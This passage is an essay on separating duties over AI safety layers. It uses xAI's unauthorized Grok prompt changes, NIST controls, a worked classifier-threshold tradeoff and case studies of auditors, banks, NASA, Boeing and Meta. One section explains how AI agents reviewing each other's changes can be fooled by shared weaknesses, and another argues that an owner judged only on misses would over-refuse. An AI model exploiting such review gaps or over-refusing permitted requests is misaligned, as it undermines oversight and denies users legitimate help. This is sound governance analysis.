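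Late the next day xAI confirmed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in a statement printed in full by the technology news site VentureBeat. This time xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but the company acknowledged that someone had circumvented it. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It did not name the employee or explain how the change got past the reviewers.

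The approval step failed differently in the two incidents. In February the employee apparently asked nobody. By May a review process existed, but at least one person could deploy a prompt without it. In Clark and Wilson's terms, xAI had a rule for people to follow, but the computer did not reliably enforce it. AC-5's second part, on access rights, addresses the same gap. The extra checks that xAI promised were therefore the right remedy, while publication and monitoring would mainly help people notice the next bad change sooner.

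Two months later Grok posted antisemitic material. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) relays xAI's explanation that a July 7 update to code elsewhere in the system had unexpectedly brought back old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours. The company did not call it unauthorised, and two people may well have approved it. A reviewer who reads only the changed lines can miss their effect on another component, so NIST also recommends checking that the affected security controls still work as intended after a change.

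The July incident also exposed a gap in what xAI was publishing. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the software developer Willison noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the posts appeared nowhere in the history of its published prompts. Willison judged the company's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested publishing every newly deployed prompt automatically. That would make publication an effective check, because outsiders can review only the text they see, and an employee who bypasses internal review has little reason to publish the new prompt.

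xAI kept publishing its prompts. In mid-July, it changed Grok's prompt to stop it from searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and posted the edit on GitHub (Willison, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI was still regularly releasing its prompts that November, when Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their leading systems. So xAI largely kept the first promise, with at least one serious omission. The second is much harder to judge from outside, because a published prompt doesn't show whether anyone approved it or whether a single employee could have replaced it.

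### Emergencies, small teams and AI agents

A two-person rule slows changes, which matters most in an emergency. If a working method for bypassing a biology classifier starts to spread online at night, the engineer on call should be able to tighten the threshold at once, since the likely harm is that some harmless requests are blocked for a few hours. NIST tells organisations to weigh the risks of dual authorisation where public safety requires an immediate response.

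Loosening a safety layer in a hurry is more dangerous than tightening one, but it is sometimes justified. For example, a faulty classifier might block every request from a hospital's software. NIST describes an audited override for such cases, in which the organisation decides in advance which roles may bypass a control and under what conditions, and the system records each use. A company could add an expiry time, so that the classifier comes back on after two hours unless a second person agrees to leave it off. Someone also needs to count the overrides. If they cluster in the week before each launch, staff are using the emergency route for ordinary business. It's hard to think of an emergency that requires deleting a safety layer's logs within the hour, except perhaps a leak of personal data.

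A small team can cover the table's twenty duties (five rows by four columns) with a few people, because the sort of dynamic policy that Nash and Poland described lets them swap roles from one change to the next. One person can propose a change, another can approve it, and a third can review it afterwards. If the safeguards team has only one classifier specialist, the approver could come from the model-building team, which at least protects against typing errors and stolen passwords. Rotation is barely possible in a group that small, so later review by an outsider matters more.

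AI agents make it harder to say what counts as a second party. An engineer could have one agent write a change to a classifier's settings and another approve it. NIST's catalogue treats a program as acting on behalf of its user, and on that reading both agents act for the same engineer. The approval would not involve a second person, and anyone who took over the engineer's account would control both agents.

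Agents that work for different people could still share weaknesses if they run on the same model. NIST has a comparable rule for content filters between secure networks. Two filters count as independent only if they use different code and different supporting libraries, since a flaw in a shared library would defeat both. Two copies of one model have nearly everything in common, so a misleading code comment that fools the copy that wrote the code may also fool the copy reviewing it. In the formula above, that pushes the reviewer's chance of missing a bad change towards 1. Consistent with this, mutual review gave unreliable results in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams of agents.

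Review can still be automated. NIST allows this if the system permits only approved review functions and keeps a record of them. An agent can check every change to a safety layer for errors a tired person would miss, and a person can still give the approval that the table requires. Because the list has only five kinds of action, that person might have a manageable number of changes to read. If people had to approve every line that agents write, they would probably start approving out of habit, which would make the second signature worthless.

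### Two parties or two departments

Separation of duties requires two qualified parties to take part in a sensitive action, and access rights that stop either from acting alone. This is a weaker requirement than ownership by a separate department. The model-building team could write a classifier's policy and train, tune and fund the classifier, and still comply, as long as the software blocked each sensitive change until a second person approved it.

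A separate department doesn't guarantee compliance either. If xAI had moved Grok's prompt to a safeguards department in April 2025 but let each member edit it alone, one of them could still have made the May change. A model-building team with an enforced approval step would have been better protected against mistakes and stolen accounts than that department.

The approver's position matters more when both people are under the same pressure. Two members of a team that is late for a launch technically satisfy the two-person rule, but an approver with no stake in the date is more likely to object. For that reason, in the table, safeguards staff rather than a second salesperson approve exempt customers. Even then, safeguards staff need only the right to refuse, not ownership of the classifier, and research on approval boards in software companies suggests that a longer chain of approval has drawbacks.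 The two-person rule can already deal with most accidents, lone fraud and stolen passwords, so an argument for giving a separate team the whole component has to be based on what the builders are rewarded for.

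## The conflict-of-interest argument for separate ownership

The usual case for a separate owner is that people who profit from a loose safety layer shouldn't decide how loose it is. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The teams that build and sell a model gain when its safety layers are looser.
2. Such gains change what people decide, including people who mean well.
3. A separate owner is less exposed to those gains.
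4. The bias that separation removes would do more damage than the loss of knowledge that comes with it.

The conclusion follows only if all of the premises are true. Someone could agree that builders are biased and still want them to own the classifier, because they think a separate team would be just as biased or wouldn't understand the model well enough.

### What a looser threshold is worth

Here is an invented example. A company's chatbot receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. The staff can set a classifier's threshold in one of two ways:

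| | Misses per day | Wrong refusals per day |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A | 50 | 500,000 |
| Setting B | 200 | 50,000 |

Setting A stops 95 percent of the harmful requests and refuses about 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. Setting B stops 80 percent and refuses about 0.05 percent. Moving from B to A prevents 150 misses at the price of 450,000 more wrong refusals, or 3,000 for each miss. If $c_m$ is the cost of a miss and $c_f$ the cost of a wrong refusal, A is the better setting when

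$$150\,c_m > 450{,}000\,c_f, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{c_m}{c_f} > 3{,}000$$

Whoever sets the classifier's threshold decides whether one miss is worse than 3,000 wrong refusals, even if they don't think of it that way. The company cannot settle this by testing the classifier.

The choice between A and B depends on whether the company counts the costs to society or only its own. Suppose each wrong refusal loses the company ten cents of business, so A pays off only if the average miss costs more than $300. Suppose also that nearly all misses do no damage, but one in a million leads to a disaster costing $1 billion. The average miss then costs society $1,000, and A is the right choice. But if the company expects to bear only a tenth of the damage, the average miss costs it $100, and B is more profitable.

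A product manager has even less reason to choose A. The wrong refusals show up in this week's usage figures, but at 200 misses a day the disaster happens about once every 14 years, and by then the manager will probably have another job.

The conflict-of-interest argument fits the product team better than the model-building team. A company can measure a model's capability with the safety layers switched off, so a strict threshold needn't lower the scores that model builders care about. Looser layers benefit them mainly by preventing launch delays when a classifier fails its tests, and by saving computing power. Failing to catch harmful use can also hurt builders quickly, as happened when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. Builders therefore benefit most clearly from loose layers when the harm is rare, comes late or falls on outsiders.

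A safety owner can be biased in the other direction. A further setting, C, misses 40 harmful requests and wrongly refuses 5 million harmless ones. Compared with A, it adds 450,000 wrong refusals for each additional miss it prevents. An owner judged only on misses will still choose C, and would do even better by blocking everything, because $c_f$ is zero for someone whose results don't include the nurses and chemistry students who get refused. A new owner would have to answer for both kinds of error to avoid replacing one bias with another.

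Internal teams are also limited in what they can correct. A safeguards team that takes its priorities from the company's leadership can correct the difference between the cost a product manager assigns to a miss and the $100 it costs the company, but it has no particular reason to account for the rest of the $1,000 that the miss costs society.

### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

Some of the best evidence that this kind of gain changes decisions comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reported a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential had to hire an outside firm every year to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for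 at most three years in a row, and risked losing their licence for false reports.

To find out what the plants emitted, the researchers had engineering colleges repeat the measurements at the same places. The auditors reported soot and dust above the legal limit at 7 percent of plants, but the colleges found it at 59 percent. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, well below what the researchers thought a proper audit would cost for most plants, so some auditors had probably not taken all the readings.

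The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, it changed four things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- The engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how well their readings matched the repeats.

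False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, from roughly 29 percent of readings to 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on honest firms replacing dishonest ones. The plants also polluted less, although almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish by cutting off their power. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

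Because plants were assigned to the new system at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the package caused the improvement, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. However, every plant in the new system got the bonus at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other, since an auditor who is paid more but not checked could simply keep the extra money. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015 and used software to assign auditors so that no official could influence the choice.

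Applied to safety layers, the trial supports the second premise well, but the third only with a condition. Gujarat's auditors had always worked for companies separate from the plants, and they misreported anyway. They became more honest when the plants could no longer choose or pay them and someone began checking their work. A safeguards department whose budget depends on the product division is in a similar position to the auditors before the reform.

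The trial also changed only the measurement. Each plant still owned and ran its own filters and scrubbers, which are a factory's closest equivalent to a safety layer. The trial is therefore better evidence for independent testing than for moving the whole safety layer to another team.

Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's comparison of two teams within a credit rating agency. Both teams judged collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency did not assign analysts to the teams at random, so the teams may have differed in more than their incentives. Still, the comparison suggests that two teams under the same leadership can reach different answers about the same risk.

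### Risk officers at banks

Banks are a closer match to the threshold problem, because their traders can earn bonuses now from risks that may ruin the bank later. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied whether a powerful risk department restrains traders at 72 publicly listed US bank holding companies, which together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

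They scored every bank each year on six facts. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the company's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance and whether it met more often than average. The outcome was tail risk, the average fall in the bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days, which was 4.7 percent for a typical bank.

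Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk departments had lower tail risk the following year. A risk-department score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 5 percent less tail risk when they compared different banks, and 13 percent less when they compared each bank with itself over time. That corresponds to an average share-price fall of roughly 4.4 or 4.1 percent on the worst days, instead of 4.7. Banks that had scored well in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and better returns during the financial crisis. As expected, high-scoring banks seemed to own fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the outsized holdings of the very largest banks.

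The study can't establish that the risk officers caused the lower risk. A bank's caution might lead it both to appoint a powerful risk officer and to avoid dangerous loans. Comparing each bank with itself over time rules out a permanently cautious culture as the explanation, but a bank that has just had a bad year could strengthen its risk department and cut its risks at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes in caution couldn't explain the whole result, though they admit that the explanations are very difficult to separate.

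The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a cleaner test. It required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared banks that the law forced to change with banks that already complied. They also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but they found no sign that the committees reduced it, and weak signs that the officers increased it. The evidence on officers is thinner because too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to run the second comparison for them (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2023). Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2021), in *Why do bank boards have risk committees?*, also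 found that setting up a committee did not lower a bank's risk on average.

These findings are compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, because the law created positions, while their score mostly measured how much influence those positions had. By 2008 every bank in their sample had some kind of risk officer, including the banks that did badly. The banks still differed in the officer's rank and pay and in how attentive the board was. A company that sets up a safeguards team to satisfy a regulator, but gives its head no standing with the people who run launches, should probably expect the Dodd-Frank result.

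A separate team could even make things worse. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after they appointed chief risk officers. They suggest that the officers favoured the derivatives because they arrived wanting to maximise returns for a given level of risk. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell adds that other managers may have let down their guard once someone else was in charge of risk. Both explanations are interpretations of a historical pattern, but both could apply to a safeguards team. The team might come to see its job as enabling launches, and the model builders might train refusals less carefully because they expect a classifier to catch what gets through.

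### What separation costs in knowledge

People who want to leave safety layers with the builders mostly dispute the fourth premise, and the invented company shows why. If one miss really is as bad as 4,000 wrong refusals, a day at setting A does as much harm as 700,000 wrong refusals, and a day at setting B does as much as 850,000. Builders who choose B out of self-interest therefore add harm equal to 150,000 wrong refusals a day. A separate team would remove that bias, but suppose it has poor access to the model and can only build a weaker classifier, with 150 misses and 600,000 wrong refusals a day. The daily harm would then equal 1.2 million wrong refusals, more than at setting B.

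With these numbers, the best arrangement is for the builders to make the classifier and someone else to choose the threshold, which gives setting A. A separate team with good access might lose much less, so the premise depends on how much worse its classifier would be than the builders'. Two disasters show what can happen when safety decisions stay with a knowledgeable but biased team.

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had hit shuttles before, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. During the flight, NASA engineers feared serious damage and asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. According to PBS (2003), the accident investigation board found that NASA had no system of checks and balances and no independent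 safety programme. Warwick, in FlightGlobal, quotes board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The board's report, as published by Spaceflight Now, called for an independent technical authority. This authority would maintain the technical standards, have sole power to grant exemptions from them, decide what counted as an anomaly, run the hazard analysis and verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power to define an anomaly mattered a great deal because the shuttle managers had in effect defined foam strikes as normal. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the shuttle programme would continue to build and fly the shuttle. The equivalent for an AI safety layer would be to move the policy, the exemptions, much of the testing and a say over release to a separate team, while leaving construction to the people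 who know the system.

NASA set up a technical authority under its chief engineer before the shuttle flew again in 2005. A new administrator soon passed much of its work to engineering managers at the agency's field centres, who were outside individual projects' chains of command. The authority continued in this looser form after the shuttle was retired. An earlier reform, after the *Challenger* accident in 1986, was less successful. A presidential commission had also asked for an independent safety organisation, and NASA created a safety office at headquarters, but by 2003 the shuttle's safety staff depended on the programme for much of their funding.

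The Boeing 737 MAX failed under a different kind of internal check. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate part of its certification work to a manufacturer's employees, largely because they know the aircraft and the agency is short of specialists. AirInsight describes these representatives as Boeing employees with special permission to act for the FAA when checking that designs meet its requirements. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) gives the deaths as 189 and 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

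A congressional investigation found that some of the representatives had information the FAA needed. Business Jet Traveler reports that in some instances a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them to the agency, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. The FAA was a separate organisation with legal power over Boeing, yet its managers overruled their own technical experts at the company's behest, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). The committee's majority staff produced the investigation's report, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), so the findings represent one party's reading of the evidence.

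Congress kept the delegation system and tried to protect the people in it. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA a say in who could serve as a representative and prohibited managers from interfering with the representatives' work. In 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference but still left room for retaliation, particularly through pay and the order in which staff would be furloughed. The protections have lasted so far, but the FAA has relaxed some of its closer supervision. It took back the final sign-off on each new MAX in 2019 and returned part of that job to Boeing in 2025.

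In both cases, people had the relevant knowledge, but nobody with the authority to act on it did. The cases show that bias can be deadly, and they make an independent decision seem worth some loss of expertise. They don't show how much worse a company's classifier would be if outsiders built it. Investigators also chose these two cases because they were disasters, and nobody holds a public inquiry into projects where engineers caught a fault because safety was part of their own job.

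### How far the cases resemble an AI company

A classifier's misses are harder to count than pollution, which a second visit can measure, because a harmful request that passes unnoticed is never labeled as harmful. An AI company could partly address this by secretly planting known harmful requests and checking whether its testers report the ones that pass. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme of this kind, in which an employer changes something at random and watches whether the inspector reports it. Planted requests would still not cover attacks that nobody in the company has thought of.

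The banks resemble AI companies most in their incentives. In both, the rewards for risk come early and steadily, the losses come late, and the person who should object works for the same chief executive as the person taking the risk. But share price, the measure of success for the banks, would work badly for AI companies because it reflects harm to shareholders. If a safety layer missed something dangerous, much of the damage would fall on people who own no shares in the company and may never have used its products.

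NASA had engineers who knew the danger and managers with a schedule to keep, and an AI company can easily have both. A large difference is that a company can tighten a classifier within hours of a bad report, while NASA could not fix *Columbia*'s wing with a software update. A launch decision about a safety layer is therefore less final than a shuttle launch, at least for harms that someone notices in time. On the other hand, people who write jailbreaks study classifiers for weak points, whereas the foam hit *Columbia*'s wing by accident.

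Boeing is the closest match to AI developers in competition and commercial pressure. Unlike most safeguards teams, its representatives were supposed to report to an outside regulator that could refuse to certify the product. But they were still Boeing employees, and years after the crashes the company could still punish them through their pay and their place in the furlough order.

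## What happened to trust-and-safety teams at social media companies

Social media companies employed people to write rules, run classifiers and pursue abusers long before companies sold access to chatbots. Most of them worked apart from the engineers who built the feeds. Safeguards teams at AI companies face similar commercial pressure, so the history of trust-and-safety teams is useful evidence on whether a separate team can resist that pressure.

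### Where companies put these teams

TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety*, a guide from the field's professional association, describes two models. In a centralised model, a single team owns the rules and their enforcement from end to end and advises product teams while a feature is still an idea. In a dispersed model, several departments each do part of the work. Even a centralised team has to report to somebody. TSPA's *Reading Between the Reporting Lines* gives product, legal, operations and information security as possible homes. At Facebook the public policy department, which deals with governments, also had a large say. Each placement probably pulls a team in a particular direction:

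| Department | What the team gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Early sight of new features, and engineers who can change them | A manager who answers for growth |
| Operations | Daily knowledge of which rules fail in practice | Hearing about features after launch, and targets for speed and cost |
| Legal | Standing to stop anything unlawful | Neglect of harms that are lawful |
| Information security | Investigators, logs and practice against adversaries | Neglect of harms that don't look like attacks, such as bullying |
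| Public policy | Knowledge of elections and local politics | Judging politicians whom colleagues are lobbying |

People on the same team can also report to different managers. According to TSPA's *Teams and Roles*, a data scientist who works with abuse investigators may report to the head of data science, who decides the data scientist's pay and promotion.

Staff without authority over a product have to persuade the people who run it. A practitioners' panel, recorded in Wikimedia Design's notes *Jen Weedon, Fay Johnson, and Juliet Shen*, recommended arguing that harmful content eventually drives users away, even if activity rises at first. The panel also recommended getting top executives to set the safety goals. The argument about losing users works only when safety also helps growth in the long run, so it doesn't help someone proposing a feature that makes people use the product less.

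### Facebook's civic integrity team

Facebook's civic integrity team, which had roughly 300 employees, handled the social network's role in elections. Heath reported in The Information that they were at the centre of disputed decisions about posts by politicians such as Donald Trump and about Facebook's influence in fragile countries such as Myanmar. They were a small fraction of the 35,000 people that Meta's *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (2021) counts as working on safety and security at the time of the election.

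In December 2020, a month after the vote, Facebook broke the team up and moved its members into Central Integrity, a larger organisation under vice president Guy Rosen. Heath reported that the team's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, was expected to look for another role. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team, later copied thousands of internal documents and gave them to regulators, Congress and the press. She told *60 Minutes* in 2021 that the break-up had made her stop trusting the company to invest what safety required.

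Facebook denied that it had downgraded the work. A spokesman told ProPublica that the company had "integrated" the team so that methods developed for elections could help with other problems, such as health. That was a reasonable motive in the first winter of Covid vaccines, and a larger group can have more influence than a small one. But Input's *Zuckerberg ditches election moderation in hot pursuit of metaverse revenue*, citing the New York Times, reported that the staff dedicated to elections had shrunk to about 60 people by 2022. Meta said that hundreds of people across more than 40 teams worked on that year's midterms. Both counts could be accurate, since Meta's includes people who also had other work.

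The break-up's effect on Facebook's users is harder to determine. ProPublica and the Washington Post found that between the vote and the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook groups carried at least 650,000 posts attacking the legitimacy of the election. The reorganisation fell in the middle of that period, but Facebook was also relaxing temporary election measures at about the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of moving 300 people from that of switching off the measures they had built. A group of US senators, in a letter reproduced by Vote Smart, attributed the relaxation to worries about growth.

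### Lobbyists and enforcement

Civic integrity and its sister teams faced opposition inside Facebook well before 2020. Horwitz and Seetharaman described one dispute in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, published in the Wall Street Journal in May 2020. Integrity staff had noticed that a small number of hyperactive users had too much influence on what everyone else saw, and proposed giving those users' activity less weight. Joel Kaplan, who led public policy, objected that the change could hurt innocent enthusiasts, such as a Girl Scout troop selling cookies. The dispute reached Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who approved the change but cut its strength by 80 percent.

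Kaplan's objection about false positives was fair, and any good review should have raised it. The problem was that it came from the department that managed relations with politicians, some of whose supporters would have lost reach. In an internal memo from December 2020 that was later disclosed, a departing data scientist complained that Facebook routinely consulted public policy staff before enforcing its rules against powerful people.

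The same concern came up again in 2022, when Meta was deciding whether political ads could deny the results of past elections. Some employees warned that a ban would damage the company's standing with Republicans, according to Zahn (2023), in *Meta ad policy allowing 2020 election denial followed warning of political backlash*. Meta then allowed the ads, but the warning may not have been the reason. A company could also allow such ads because it doesn't want to judge political claims.

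### What the 2021 documents show about engagement

Haugen's documents are more revealing about ranking, the software that decides which posts each user sees. Hagey and Horwitz reconstructed one case in their Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021). In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that it predicted would produce "meaningful social interactions", a measure built from likes, comments and shares. Its researchers found that angry and misleading posts did well under this system. One suspected cause was a component that favoured posts likely to be reshared through a long chain of users.

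In spring 2020 Facebook removed that component for posts about politics and health. Integrity staff wanted to remove it more widely, but according to an internal account of a meeting with Zuckerberg that April, he was unwilling if the change would materially reduce the interactions measure.

The staff won part of what they asked for, but on most topics the company would give up very little engagement, its measure of the product's success, for a safer feed. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Zuckerberg wrote in October 2021 that the company constantly used research to improve its products and that putting profit over safety made no sense for a business whose advertisers dislike harmful content.

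Integrity staff could build classifiers that removed or demoted posts, but the people responsible for engagement owned the main ranking formula. In much the same way, an AI company's safeguards team does not own the refusals trained into a model.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

Reviewers at Meta used to check new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate before launch. Product teams could not release an update until the reviewers approved it. Meta's agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the privacy reviews.

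NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) used internal documents to describe Meta's new system for assessing product risks. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team then verifies that it has met them. Human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to request it. Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of assessments and was considering automating assessments of AI safety and risks to young people.

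Michel Protti, who ran the programme, said the aim was to simplify decisions. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still handle new and complex problems. It also wanted to move faster because it was competing with TikTok and OpenAI. Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, thought automated checks could reduce duplicated work but needed human review.

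Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected more to letting product managers judge risks than to the software. Krieger told NPR that product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Past self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. The privacy group EPIC argued that AI cannot accurately assess risks that depend on how people and technology interact.

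Krieger's objection seems the more serious one. An AI reviewer might well be more consistent than a tired employee, and Meta could measure that, but the product team now also decides whether its project is unusual enough to need a human reviewer. This gives the team a power very similar to one that the investigators of the *Columbia* accident wanted to take away from the shuttle programme, that of deciding what counts as an anomaly. NPR's documents indicated that Meta's Irish headquarters would still make decisions about products and data in the EU, so EU users may have kept more protection, even apart from Article 41 of the Digital Services Act.

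That October, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, more than 100 of them according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, reported Protti's explanation that technology could now handle routine processes. By March 2026, Meta had widened the programme from privacy to risk in general. Protti (2026) wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, that AI does a first pass in most cases while experts double-check it, and that manual work should be the fallback.

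Protti presented this as catching problems earlier, while engineers are still writing the code, which is an advantage over a review just before launch. But the post includes no error rates or figures on how often an expert reverses the AI. On a separate page about its privacy programme, Meta calls the entire company its "first line of defence". The jobs that Meta cut belong to the second line in the three lines scheme.

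### Who could refuse a safety change

Court cases in 2026 produced testimony and internal messages about who at Meta made the final decisions. Several concern Take a Break, an Instagram feature that suggests a pause after a user has been in the app for a set time. Meta launched it in December 2021 and left it off by default.

In 2022, George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team, had to find out how many teenagers used an opt-in feature. Volichenko told a jury in Oakland, California, that roughly two in every thousand did. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports that staff considered switching the feature on for everyone, but the company refused because it expected its core metrics to fall. Volichenko testified that several levels of managers would have had to explain any large fall to the people above them.

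Michigan Public (2026) reported that another internal document put use by teenagers at 1.8 percent at one point. According to The Jerusalem Post, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied stalling and called the early figures "entirely moot" because Instagram made the feature the default for teenagers in September 2024. A lawyer for the states pointed out that they had sued Meta the year before that change.

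According to *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* (Bell, 2026), employees had limited Mosseri's exposure to data on teen safety. Mosseri testified that he had not known. If employees did limit what he saw, a wellbeing team could measure a problem accurately and still fail to inform the person with the power to fix it. IEEE's requirement of direct reporting to management is meant to prevent this.

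Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later returned as a contractor, testified that the company based reviews and compensation for staff on user-facing products mostly on user numbers and time spent, so safety became "an afterthought" (Fortune, 2026). He also said that major design changes happened only when Zuckerberg ordered them. On cross-examination, he conceded that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, some of them well qualified, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026). Both can be true, since a company can hire good safety staff and still leave design decisions to others.

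Messages from a separate case, brought by New Mexico, bear most directly on safety layers because they concern AI chatbots. Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote in January 2024 that offering adults romantic AI characters representing minors was not defensible. The company's global head of safety, Antigone Davis, reportedly supported blocking them. According to a February 2024 summary quoted by Storyboard18, Zuckerberg thought AI companions should be less restricted than safety staff wanted. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that he approved minors' access to companions that staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

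Staff had also asked for a parental control that would turn the chatbots off. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes a message in which an employee described pushing hard for the control and meeting resistance from the leaders of the generative AI group, who cited Zuckerberg's decision. Of the eight parts of ownership, the safety staff could help write the policy but did not control release or the off switch.

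Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, so they record how colleagues understood the decision. They also show him opposing explicit conversations with minors.

Several Meta executives opposed beauty filters on Instagram in 2020 and planned to confront Zuckerberg, according to Hughes (2026), in *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears*. An opinion article, EPPC's *Under oath, Meta's Zuckerberg showed why Big Tech can't police itself*, cites internal documents in which 18 experts warned that filters imitating plastic surgery could harm teenage girls. Zuckerberg and Mosseri nevertheless lifted a temporary ban. Zuckerberg testified that Meta had paused some filters after outside feedback about possible harm, the Daily Journal reported.

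The Oakland trial ended in its second week with a settlement worth up to $17.2 billion, in which Meta denied liability. According to PPC Land (2026), the agreement requires Meta to disable such filters for teenagers in the participating states and, by default, interrupt their use with pauses. Staff had raised both ideas internally years earlier. New Mexico's case went to judgment. Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* reported that a judge had found a public nuisance and ordered safety measures, including safeguards for AI chatbots. Meta said it would appeal.

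The settlement took particular settings out of Meta's control and added an outside auditor, whom Meta and the states choose together. It did not change Meta's organisation chart. The auditor can see internal data and communications and must publish a summary of each final report. Meta pays for the work and sees each draft before the final version. This resembles the old arrangement in Gujarat, except that Meta cannot choose a lenient auditor on its own.

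### The cuts at X

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022 and reduced its safety staff within months. X told Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, that its trust-and-safety staff had fallen by a third worldwide and the number of moderators it employed directly had fallen by more than half (*Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*). Information Age reported that the number of safety engineers fell from 279 to 55 by May 2023.

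Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that Twitter had shrunk from just under 8,000 employees to about 1,500. That is a cut of about 80 percent, the same as for safety engineers and much deeper than for trust and safety as a whole. Musk therefore does not seem to have singled out the safety engineers, though working in a separate function did not protect them from the cuts.

The regulator's report found that X became slower to respond to users' reports of hateful content, taking 20 percent longer for tweets and 75 percent longer for direct messages. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech in English was about 50 percent higher from the purchase to June 2023 than in the months before the purchase.

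Staff cuts may explain some of that rise, but X changed many other things at the same time. It reinstated thousands of banned accounts, including just under 200 that it had suspended for hateful conduct. It also loosened some rules, which even a fully staffed team would have had to apply, and began selling the badge that had marked verified accounts. Some users probably behaved differently because they expected Musk to be lenient.

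### Interviews with responsible-AI staff

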